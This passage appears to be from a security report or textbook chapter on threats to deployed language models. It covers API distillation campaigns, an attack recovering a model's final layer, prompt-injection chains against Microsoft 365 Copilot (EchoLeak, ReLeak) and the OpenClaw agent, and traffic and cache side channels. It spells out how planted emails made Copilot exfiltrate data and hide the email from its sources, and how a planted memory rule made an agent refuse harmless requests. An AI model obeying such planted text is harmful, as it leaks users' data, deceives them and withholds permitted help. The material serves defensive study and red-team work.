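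## Customers who copy a model through its API: the distillation campaigns of 2026

A company that wants to copy Claude needs no more access than Franco had, and it rarely needs a jailbreak. It asks for working code, a solved equation or an analysis of a spreadsheet, and there is no reason for Claude to refuse. The company can then train a rival model on a few million of these answers, each harmless on its own.

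Answers that include Claude's reasoning are more useful for distillation because the copier's own model, called the student, can learn the method as well as the result.

### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory accusing six Chinese firms of copying American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the firms had taken billions of tokens through millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

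Most of the techniques they describe hide who is sending the requests. The firms bought access through "transfer stations", grey-market proxies that get around the American companies' regional restrictions. They sent requests through cloud providers and through resellers whose systems strip out identifying data, and they shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another. The firms also checked the quality of the answers in case the provider had begun to tamper with them. MiniMax moved its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

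The advisory is more convincing on methods than on particulars. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both American models came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 at the start of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the American models still came out after the stated period. They also write that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that this is an inference and that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns.

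### Anthropic's counts

In the same month, September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave figures for Anthropic's own models. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek, and 3.4 million in 17 days to Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) had attributed over 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax combined.

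For four of the companies, Anthropic also gives enough detail to estimate how hard they worked each account:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Period | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | 1 day | over 3,500 | about 850 |
| Zhipu, extracting reasoning | 770,609 | 10 days | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days | over 1,500 | about 13 |
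| Moonshot, forwarding customers' requests | almost 300,000 | 10 days | 5,380 | about 6 |

A daily usage limit on each account might have caught Alibaba but would have missed Moonshot, whose accounts were no busier than an ordinary person's.

Moonshot's prompts also looked ordinary, because real people had written them. Anthropic found that Moonshot was secretly forwarding requests from users of its Kimi model to Claude, showing those users Claude's answers, and saving at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did the same to some of its own customers. A filter for strange prompts would catch little of this traffic.

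These counts therefore don't measure training data. Some of Moonshot's exchanges may only have served customers, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. The counts also leave out copying done without the copier's own accounts. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from apps and routing services that had logged their users' conversations with Claude.

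### How Anthropic attributed the traffic

Anthropic looks for irregular account metadata that points to a proxy network, then tries to trace the network's traffic to a particular organisation before acting. If it instead banned accounts one at a time, a large operation could keep running. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

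Some of the traffic contained clues to its origin. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning, and Xiaomi replayed conversations users had with its own MiMo models. But proxy networks make the origin harder to identify. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account alone does not identify a lab.

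Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, but it describes its methods only broadly, gives no error rate, and has a commercial interest in the outcome. The agencies' advisory names five of the same companies, which offers some support, but it is not fully independent because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. The existence of large, disguised campaigns seems well supported, though the exact split between companies is less certain.

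### How much distillation explains

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and *Model Distillation*, a British government guide, presents the technique as a way to get useful models that cost less to run. Distillation is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Using stolen credit cards and API keys, as Anthropic says the proxy services do, is illegal.

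Chinese officials reject the accusations. In July 2026 the commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. After the advisory, Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported. None of the six companies answered requests for comment.

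People who accept that the copying happened disagree about how much it achieved. The three agencies call distillation the core of the six firms' development strategy. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that abilities gained this way may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

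The number of exchanges measures how much a company took, which doesn't establish how much its model learned. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. A large effect is therefore plausible, but Anthropic gives no figures, and a student model's performance also depends on its maker's other data, engineers and computers.

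Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to assign credit. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on significant amounts of data from Fable 5. But because Fable 5 was suspended in June, it had been available for only about 18 days when Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Data from Fable 5 could therefore have shaped only the last stage of K3's training. Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign mostly concerns the older Opus models and doesn't mention Fable.

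### API features that reveal a model's internals

A provider can make copying easier through features that look harmless. For example, Anthropic's API withheld Claude's full reasoning and returned a coded reference to it, so that a later request could continue from that reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning in new sessions. A common way to get Claude to reveal its reasoning is to change the part of the conversation that comes before it, and Fable 5.1 now blocks such changes for new API accounts.

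In an earlier case, token scores gave away part of a model's weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited the last step of a language model's computation. By that point the model has reduced the prompt to a list of *h* numbers, the hidden vector **x**. It multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix **W** to get a score for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary:

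**z** = **W****x**.

The scores **z** then determine the probabilities. The hidden size *h* is much smaller than the vocabulary size *l*. In one Llama model, for example, *h* is 4,096 and *l* is 32,000.

Every list of scores is a mixture of the same *h* columns of **W**. However many lists an attacker collects, at most *h* will be independent, and the rest will be combinations of those. The number of independent lists, called the rank, reveals the hidden size.

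Suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden size of 2. If the hidden vector is (*a*, *b*), its matrix gives the tokens the scores *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and 2*a* − *b*. Three prompts produce these results:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (the attacker can't see it) | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Second | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
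| Third | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The second list of scores isn't a multiple of the first, so the hidden size must be at least 2. The third list is exactly twice the first plus the second, so it adds nothing new. Every further list will also be a mixture of the first two, so the attacker can conclude that the hidden size is 2.

Placed side by side as columns, the first two lists equal **W** multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix. So besides the size, the attacker learns the final layer up to an unknown change of coordinates.

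Real models round their numbers, so one list is never an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculated how much each independent direction contributed to the scores and looked for a sharp drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a hidden size of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047.

The remaining obstacle was that no commercial API the researchers knew of returned full lists of scores. OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens to steer the model's output. An attacker could combine these features by raising different tokens in turn, bringing each one into the top five and working out its original score relative to a reference token. Each query yielded four new scores. For a hidden size of 2,048, the attack needs slightly more than 2,048 prompts and as many scores for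 each, or about 4.2 million scores and just over a million queries.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
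| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the paper suggests is to stop customers from adjusting scores and viewing log probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. An attacker can still infer the scores by adjusting them until the model outputs a different token.

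The stolen layer had little practical use. It revealed the model's width, a clue to its total size, but Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the deeper layers. An intruder who steals the weights gets every layer. Carlini and colleagues left open whether their attack was more dangerous than distillation, and the campaigns of 2026 suggest that it has not been more dangerous so far.

### Measuring extraction

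Attack success rates are a poor measure of the threat from this attacker, because most of its requests are ones the model is meant to answer. The rate can mislead even when the attacker is trying to extract hidden reasoning. One lab sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract its reasoning. Anthropic's defences stopped the vast majority, so a tester would have recorded a success rate close to zero, but the lab then built a larger campaign on the techniques that had worked.

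A red team should instead measure how much it can extract per account, per dollar and per day before the provider detects it. If an attacker runs *a* accounts, each sending *r* requests a day, and the provider finds the whole group after *d* days, the haul is

*a* × *r* × *d*.

Suppose an attacker wants 10 million exchanges and has 5,000 accounts that each send 50 requests a day, so the campaign takes 40 days. If the provider links the accounts and bans them all after seven days, the attacker gets 1.75 million exchanges and needs six such groups, or up to 30,000 accounts, to finish. A provider that bans only the busiest accounts may never notice the campaign, because each account sends so few requests. The test should therefore include linked accounts with different payment details and networks, and it should continue after the first ban to measure how quickly the traffic recovers.

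The cost per exchange depends on how the attacker buys access. With a flat-fee subscription, each answer costs less the more the attacker uses it, which is one reason the agencies tell providers to compare usage with subscriptions. Proxies also resell access at a fraction of the official price, so a red team that pays list prices will overestimate the attacker's costs. To test for leaks of internals, a red team can follow Carlini and colleagues by switching each API option on and off, alone and in combination, and recording how much an attacker could extract per dollar.

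The number of answers an attacker collects is only part of the result, because some defences make each answer less useful for training. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and the agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A red team can test these measures by training one small student model on defended answers and another on undefended ones, then comparing their abilities.

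The Next Web points out that when a provider alters its answers to suspected copiers, honest customers it wrongly suspects also get worse answers and have no way to know. A provider should also run its detector on legitimate heavy users, such as a software company with hundreds of programmers, and count how many it flags.

Even a thorough test of one provider's models will miss part of the problem, because attackers can move to another provider. Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's cybersecurity abilities because of the model's safeguards, then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards it considered weaker.

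### Threat model: a company that copies a hosted model

- Goal: enough answers, especially in reasoning, coding and agent tasks, to improve a competing model. No single answer matters much.
- Knowledge: public documentation, expertise in training models, and whatever thousands of test requests reveal about the defences.
- Access: black-box, or grey-box where the API gives out token probabilities or reasoning. A company that buys transcripts needs no account at all.
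- Resources: thousands of accounts, proxy networks that replace banned ones, and the staff and computers of an AI laboratory.
- What the defender can see and undo: the provider can log exchanges, link and ban accounts, demand proof of identity, and make answers less useful for training. It sees only its own part of a campaign spread over several providers, and it cannot recall transcripts or remove what a student model has learned.

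## Outsiders who plant text for the model to read: Microsoft 365 Copilot

Someone who wants to steal from a business through Microsoft 365 Copilot may not need an account, whereas the companies that copied Claude needed thousands. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats, and only employees can use it. But anyone can email an employee, and Copilot may read that email later while looking for an answer.

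In this kind of indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim and the attacker never uses the chat. When an employee asks an innocent question, Copilot carries out the theft with the employee's own permissions.

### Why a model can mistake an email for an order

When an employee asks Copilot about parental leave, the model receives the emails Copilot finds in the same run of text as Microsoft's instructions and the employee's question. Developers can label an email as outside content, but the label is also text, and the model can still follow instructions in the email.

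Databases once had a similar problem, and programmers solved it by sending the command and the data separately. If a customer types a command into the surname box, the database searches for that text as a surname instead of running it. A language model has no separate channel for data.

Training the model to ignore every instruction in an email would make it much less useful. If a manager writes "please send me the March figures by Friday", a good assistant should find the figures and draft a reply. A malicious email can have exactly the same form. The two differ in who sent them and what the employee wants, and the model may not be able to tell either from the wording.

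### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about a chain of flaws in Copilot that it called EchoLeak. The attack was "zero-click", meaning that the victim did not have to open the email or follow a link. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how it worked. The outsider controlled only the text of one email, and the rest happened inside Microsoft's products:

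1. The email passed Microsoft's injection filter, a classifier that should stop such messages from reaching the model. The researchers had written it as if to a human colleague, with no mention of AI.
2. An employee asked Copilot a question, and Copilot's search retrieved the email along with genuine company material.
3. The model followed the email's instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information it could see and added it to the end of a web address.
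4. Copilot's answer included that address as the location of an image. Copilot normally removes outside links and images from its answers, but it failed to recognise one of the less common ways of writing them.
5. The employee's browser tried to load the image. The browser would only load images from a list of approved sites, most of them Microsoft's. One was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched any address it received, so it passed the request, with the secret in it, to the attacker's server.

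The researchers had first found weaker versions of the attack. One required the employee to click a link, and another required them to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar SharePoint site. The version that used the Teams service required neither action.

The second step depended on luck. To improve their odds, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on several everyday staff matters and repeated the instructions in each, because a short email about one subject would match few questions. The attack worked without a subtler method they had considered, which required knowing how Copilot's search engine converts text into numbers for comparison, details Microsoft does not publish.

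Copilot could read the employee's mailbox, OneDrive files, Teams chats and any internal SharePoint sites the employee had access to. The attack could leak anything Copilot had retrieved from these sources for the conversation, as well as the chat history. The email also included an instruction to its reader never to refer to it, "for compliance reasons". Copilot therefore left the email out of the sources it listed, and the employee would have had little reason to suspect anything.

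Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished the patch in May 2025, about four months after the report, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. Customers did not have to install anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence of malicious use, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

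Researchers dispute how new the attack was. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, calls it the first known prompt injection to achieve concrete data theft in a production AI system. Zenity Labs, another security company, replied that researchers had known the techniques for one to two years and had already demonstrated some of them on Copilot. Ravia answered that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at the malicious material or could extract only very limited data. The attack seems to have combined known techniques in a new way, and because the techniques were known, the four months that the repair took are harder to excuse.

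Ravia does not say which change blocked which step. A better injection filter would have acted on the first step, stricter removal of links on the fourth, and a shorter list of approved sites on the fifth. Blocking any one of these steps would have stopped this particular attack, so the fact that EchoLeak no longer works does not show that Microsoft fixed more than one.

### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026 the same team, by then part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click chains in Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*. Each began as EchoLeak had, with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question, and each took the data out by a different route:

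| Route | How the data left | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Images (CVE-2026-124115) | Copilot put the data in an image's address. The browser loaded the image through Bing, whose servers passed the data on. | 15 November |
| Files (CVE-2026-124132) | Copilot saved a document containing a link with the data in it. Microsoft's background processing of the file then sent the data out. | 11 November |
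| Code (CVE-2026-78501) | Copilot ran code in a sandbox that should have had no network connection. The researchers got around the restriction and sent the data directly. | 17 September |

The file route worked even if the employee never opened the document. In tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, according to the Russian report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email") (Antipov, 2026). Microsoft had guaranteed in its documentation that the code sandbox had no incoming or outgoing traffic.

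The code flaw scored 8.6 for severity, up from an initial 7.4. Antipov could not confirm public scores for the other two. Cato had reported all three between 29 July and 20 August, so Microsoft took four to seven weeks to fix the code flaw and about 12 to 16 weeks to fix each of the others.

Cato knew of no real attacks or affected customers. That is only moderately reassuring, because in all three chains the data reached the attacker's systems directly from Microsoft's. A company watching its own network might have seen only an employee's browser loading an image from Bing. Microsoft could look for victims much more easily than Cato or the customers could.

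ReLeak is fairly strong evidence that the 2025 repairs closed a particular route but left the underlying weakness in place. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reported that Microsoft's injection defences failed to block any of the three chains. The image route is especially strong evidence of this because Bing was already on the list of approved image sites that Ravia published in 2025, and the 2026 attack used it as EchoLeak had used the Teams service.

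Microsoft had a more recent warning in Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June. *SearchLeak* described an attack chain that used a similar route through Bing and could steal emails, login codes and private files after a single click. Cato reported its own Bing flaw at least six weeks later, so a similar route was still open then, whatever Microsoft had done about SearchLeak.

The other two routes came from Copilot's ability to write files and run code, which also makes it more useful. Faisal quotes Cato's view that "too little progress has been made". Cato benefits from pessimism because it sells protection for AI systems, but the history of the Bing route supports its view.

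Finding such flaws is also getting easier. Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. A criminal could do the same on their own Copilot subscription before sending anything to a victim.

### The victim's permissions and the assistant's tools

Willison's blog post *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* attributes such thefts to a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. All three depend on how the assistant is built and configured, not on the model's weights. Administrators decide what private data the assistant can read, and its developers decide what outside text reaches it and which tools it has.

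An attacker could send the same email to a receptionist and a finance director. It might extract a rota from the receptionist's Copilot and details of an unannounced merger from the director's, even though the attacker's skill, knowledge and budget are the same in both cases.

Copilot's tools matter as much as its permissions. In EchoLeak, the attacker had to put all the instructions in the email and could then only wait for the result. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack that used one malicious document to give an outsider a live connection to the victim's Copilot session. The outsider could send a prompt, read the answer and decide what to ask for next.

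Ravia's team knew that Copilot ran on GPT-4, but this helped very little because the attack relied only on GPT-4's general ability to follow complicated instructions. They did need to know the product around the model: what the filter missed, which links Copilot removed and which sites the browser trusted. Any customer can find these things out by experiment. This attacker has less than black-box access, since they cannot send a prompt or see an answer, but they may still get the contents of a director's mailbox.

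The number of tries is unusual too. Suppose 500 employees receive the email, each asks Copilot ten questions a day, and Copilot retrieves the email for one question in a thousand. The model then reads it

500 × 10 × 0.001 = 5

times a day. The employees make the attacker's attempts for free, and there is no account for Microsoft to ban.

A red team imitating this attacker should therefore start with an outside email address and several test employees who have different permissions. It can place fake secrets in their files, send the emails, have the employees ask ordinary questions, and check whether any secret reaches a server outside the company. It should keep that server running after the conversations end, or it will miss leaks like the one through saved files. It should also repeat the test whenever the assistant gets a new tool, even if the model has not changed.

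### An agent on the user's own machine

OpenClaw is an agent that people can run on their own computers and direct through messaging apps. It can remember things between sessions, install plug-ins called skills, and run commands with extensive rights over the machine. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, analyse three attackers, the first two of which have close parallels in Microsoft's products:

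| Attacker | What they control | Parallel in Microsoft's products |
|---|---|---|
| External-content attacker | Web pages, files or other material that the agent reads | The emails in EchoLeak and ReLeak |
| Supply-chain attacker | A plug-in, software package or outside tool that the agent uses | A malicious skill in Copilot Cowork |
| Malicious tenant | A legitimate account on an installation that several people share | None in the cases above |

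PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a malicious skill that could receive commands from the attacker's server and send back whatever the agent could read, such as the user's emails, shared files and earlier chats. A supply-chain attacker has to persuade someone to install something, but then gets code running inside the agent. A malicious tenant already has an account and tries to break out of it to reach other users' memory or run commands on the host.

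Deng and colleagues assume that none of the three attackers can see the model's internal computations. They also treat the weights, the operating system and the core of the agent as trustworthy, which excludes attacks such as poisoned weights. The attackers could still do a lot.

In one demonstration, text in a web page made the agent drop its task and print a phrase the attacker had chosen. This is harmless in itself, but it shows that a stranger's page can override the user. In another, the attacker planted a false policy rule in the agent's memory, and the agent kept refusing harmless requests in later sessions. Such a rule keeps working until somebody finds and deletes it, whereas EchoLeak needed Copilot to retrieve the email again for each theft. A third attack assembled a script from steps that each looked innocent, and the script used up the computer's resources until its services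 failed.

These case studies show what can happen, but not how often. For the supply chain, Deng and colleagues cite an audit that found security vulnerabilities in about 26% of community-contributed tools. Most of those vulnerabilities are presumably mistakes rather than planted deliberately, but attackers can exploit mistakes too.

At worst, an injected email made Copilot leak what one employee could read. OpenClaw can also change the machine it runs on. Its owner can switch off the sandbox and the checks on plug-in signatures, perhaps because they are inconvenient, while Microsoft's customers can't switch off Copilot's sandbox. OpenClaw's owner also has to find and repair any damage, whereas Microsoft could fix ReLeak for every customer from its own servers.

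### What the defences can do

Some defences lower the odds of an attack, and others remove a step that it needs. Suppose a filter misses one malicious email in ten, Copilot retrieves one in five of those that get through, and the model obeys half of the ones it reads. The chance that an email succeeds is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01,

so a thousand emails cause about ten leaks. A filter twice as good still allows five. If the data has no way out, there are no leaks, however often the model obeys.

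**Separating data from instructions.** Developers can filter incoming text, mark outside content in the prompt, or train the model to prefer its user's instructions. These methods make attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule them out, and the results so far are poor. Microsoft's filter missed EchoLeak in 2025, and its injection defences stopped none of the three ReLeak chains in 2026. Researchers built these four chains to succeed, so we can't use them to estimate what share of ordinary attacks the filter catches, and it may well stop most clumsy ones. But a determined attacker can keep rewriting an email until it passes. Ravia also says that good examples of real injections are scarce, which makes such filters hard to train.

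Under the principle of least privilege, an assistant should have only the access its current task requires. Ravia proposes more specifically that an email from outside the organization should not be able to make the model use internal data without the user's consent. One way to apply this would be to block Copilot from opening confidential files once an outside email has entered the conversation. That would have prevented much of what EchoLeak could do, but it would also prevent Copilot from telling an employee whether a supplier's offer fits the department's budget, because the answer depends on both the supplier's email and the internal figures.

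**Blocking the routes data can leave by** is the most dependable defence against theft when it works, because it does not rely on the model's judgement. But it is hard to find every route. Microsoft had restricted links, images and the sandbox's network connection, and researchers got around all three. An assistant that can send email has a route out by design. Blocking a route also does not prevent other kinds of harm. For example, a planted email could still get the assistant to give an employee the wrong bank account number for an invoice.

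An assistant can ask for the user's approval before it sends a message, runs a command or shares a file. The Copilot attacks avoided this check because nobody expects to be asked before an image loads or a document is processed in the background. Approval also works badly when the attacker splits the harm into steps that each look harmless, as in the OpenClaw script. Users need to see what data will leave and where it will go, and the requests must be few enough that they keep reading them.

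The 2025 hijacking of ChatGPT Agent is one of the few complete attack chains of this kind with a measured success rate, which was about half. OpenAI fixed the flaw in one business day, whereas Microsoft's fixes to Copilot took weeks or months. During that time, Microsoft's customers could do little except restrict what Copilot could read. As far as Ravia knows, no administrator setting would have prevented EchoLeak.

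Deng and colleagues criticise defences that protect only one point in an agent, because an attack can enter at one stage and do its damage at another, sometimes much later. The Copilot cases support this criticism. A company has good reason to combine all four defences, but if it can test only one thoroughly, the exits are probably the best choice for preventing theft, because a leak through any of them is unambiguous and easy to detect in a test.

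### Threat model: an outsider who plants text

- Goal: private data from the victim's files and messages, or control over what the agent does.
- Knowledge: how the product handles links, files and tools, which an attacker can learn from an ordinary subscription. Details of the model hardly matter.
- Access: no account and no prompts, only the ability to send an email, publish a page or offer a plug-in. The victim's permissions and the assistant's tools determine how far the attack reaches.
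- Resources: small. An email costs almost nothing, the victims' own questions supply the attempts, and AI agents can help to develop the attack.
- What the defender can see and undo: a log of retrieved documents can reveal the planted text even when the answer doesn't mention it. The provider of a hosted assistant can close an exit for everyone, and the owner of a local agent must repair it alone. Neither can recover data that has left.

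## Eavesdroppers and fellow tenants in the cloud: leaks through packet sizes and response times

An eavesdropper who records Wi-Fi traffic in a café has even less access to a chatbot than the outsider who emails a Copilot user. The eavesdropper cannot get any text to the model or read the encrypted conversation, but can see the size and arrival time of each packet. Another customer of the same provider cannot see that traffic, but can send prompts and time the replies. Both attackers can use these side channels to learn something about the victim's conversation without taking part in it.

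### How an encrypted answer gives away its subject

Chatbots usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. To do this, the server streams the answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it.

TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the content of a message but not its length. The encrypted version is as long as the original plus a fixed number of bytes. Suppose a model sends "Money laundering is illegal" as four tokens of 5, 11, 3 and 8 characters, counting the spaces, and the packaging adds 200 bytes to each. An eavesdropper sees packets of 205, 211, 203 and 208 bytes and can subtract 200 from each to get the token lengths. The time between packets also leaks information, because some serving software produces easily predicted tokens faster than others.

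*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can spot unauthorised agents, describes a 2024 attack that used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried only to recognise a topic, but on many more services. They took 100 ways of asking whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing, and tested them on 20 wordings not used in training.

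They scored the attack by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect classifier scores 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models, and packet sizes alone were usually enough. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

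### Why precision matters more than accuracy

In that test, nearly half the conversations were about money laundering. On a real network, almost none would be.

Suppose an internet provider carries a million chatbot conversations a day, of which 100 are about a banned subject. A classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Its accuracy is 99%, which is lower than the 99.99% of a program that never flags anything. Each day it flags 99 conversations about the subject and 9,999 about other things, so fewer than one in a hundred of its flags is correct.

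A more cautious classifier might catch only 20 of the 100 but wrongly flag one ordinary conversation in 100,000. It would produce about 30 alarms a day, 20 of them correct. It would miss most of its targets, but it would be much more useful to a police force deciding whom to investigate.

If there are *N* ordinary conversations for each one on the subject, the classifier's recall is *r*, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of ordinary conversations, then

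precision = *r* / (*r* + *N* × *f*).

McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to *N* = 10,000. These are six of the 28 models:

| Model | AUPRC | Precision at 20% recall | Precision at 50% recall | Tokens per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o mini (from OpenAI) | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (from OpenAI) | 98.0% | 100% | 10.5% | 1.0 |
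| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 17.7 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 2.2 |

Seventeen models had a projected precision of 100% at 20% recall, and eight still had 100% at 50% recall. The sudden drop for GPT-4.1 mini suggests that these projections rest on little data. The published figures fit a test with about 2,340 ordinary conversations. One false alarm among them gives *f* = 1/2,340, and the formula then gives a precision of 10.5% at 50% recall, exactly the table's figure for GPT-4.1 mini. A projected precision of 100% therefore seems to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in about 2,340 conversations.

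That result is statistically compatible with an actual false-alarm rate as high as 0.13%. At that rate, precision at 20% recall would be about 1.5%. The study therefore doesn't show whether mass surveillance by this method would work. Microsoft's public account of the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), says that the precision figures are projections limited by the test data. An eavesdropper could also do better than the researchers did, since the attack improved with more training data.

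The danger is much clearer for someone already under suspicion. If one in ten of that person's conversations is about the subject, *N* is only 9. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.13%, precision at 50% recall would be about 98%.

### What the providers fixed

McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act or never answered.

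OpenAI's fix adds random text of varying length to every streamed message, so that the packet size no longer reveals the token's length. Microsoft Azure copied this, and Mistral did something similar. In a test on GPT-4o mini running on Azure, the padding reduced the AUPRC only from 97.5% to 92.9%, yet Microsoft says the remaining risk is no longer practical. Projections that account for base rates give this claim some support. In the original tests, models with an AUPRC between 91% and 94% had a projected precision of under 2% at 20% recall. But at 5% recall, some of them still had a projected precision of 100%, so an eavesdropper who only needs to catch a few people might still succeed.

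Providers can also send several tokens together, which makes the text appear in bursts. Sending five at a time removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, but the attack still scored 94.8% against GPT-4o mini. Mixing in fake packets keeps the text flowing but doubles or triples the traffic, and it also protects only partially.

A later study, from September 2026, shows that the leak also affects models other than commercial chatbots. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten small open-weight models on their own server. A classifier using packet sizes and timing identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, against 10% for guessing. It identified which of six kinds of request the user had made, such as writing code or summarising, with 76.7% accuracy. When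 teams of agents worked together, it identified which of ten kinds of task they were doing with up to 90.7% accuracy.

The classifier only had to choose from a short list it had trained on, which is much easier than finding one conversation in 10,000. The study also didn't test the padding that OpenAI and others have added, so it is uncertain how well that padding would withstand a better-trained attacker.

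### How a shared cache gives away a prompt

The second attacker exploits prompt caching, which providers use to save money. Before answering, a model processes the whole prompt and calculates a set of intermediate numbers for each token. In chat models, these numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin with the same text produce the same numbers for that text. A provider can store the numbers and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* says this can cut the wait for the first token by up to 80% and the cost of input by up to 90%.

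If all customers share one cache, an attacker can use the speed of a reply to learn what others have sent. An attacker who suspects that someone is working on a particular contract can send its opening pages. A fast reply suggests that another customer recently sent the same text. This could confirm that a leaked document is genuine or that a merger is being prepared, though it doesn't reveal which customer sent the text.

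Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024, using their own accounts as both victim and attacker:

1. The victim's account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else could have sent by chance.
2. The attacker's account sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, asked for a single token in reply, and measured the time.
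3. For comparison, they also timed prompts that were entirely new.
4. They collected 250 times of each kind and compared them with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

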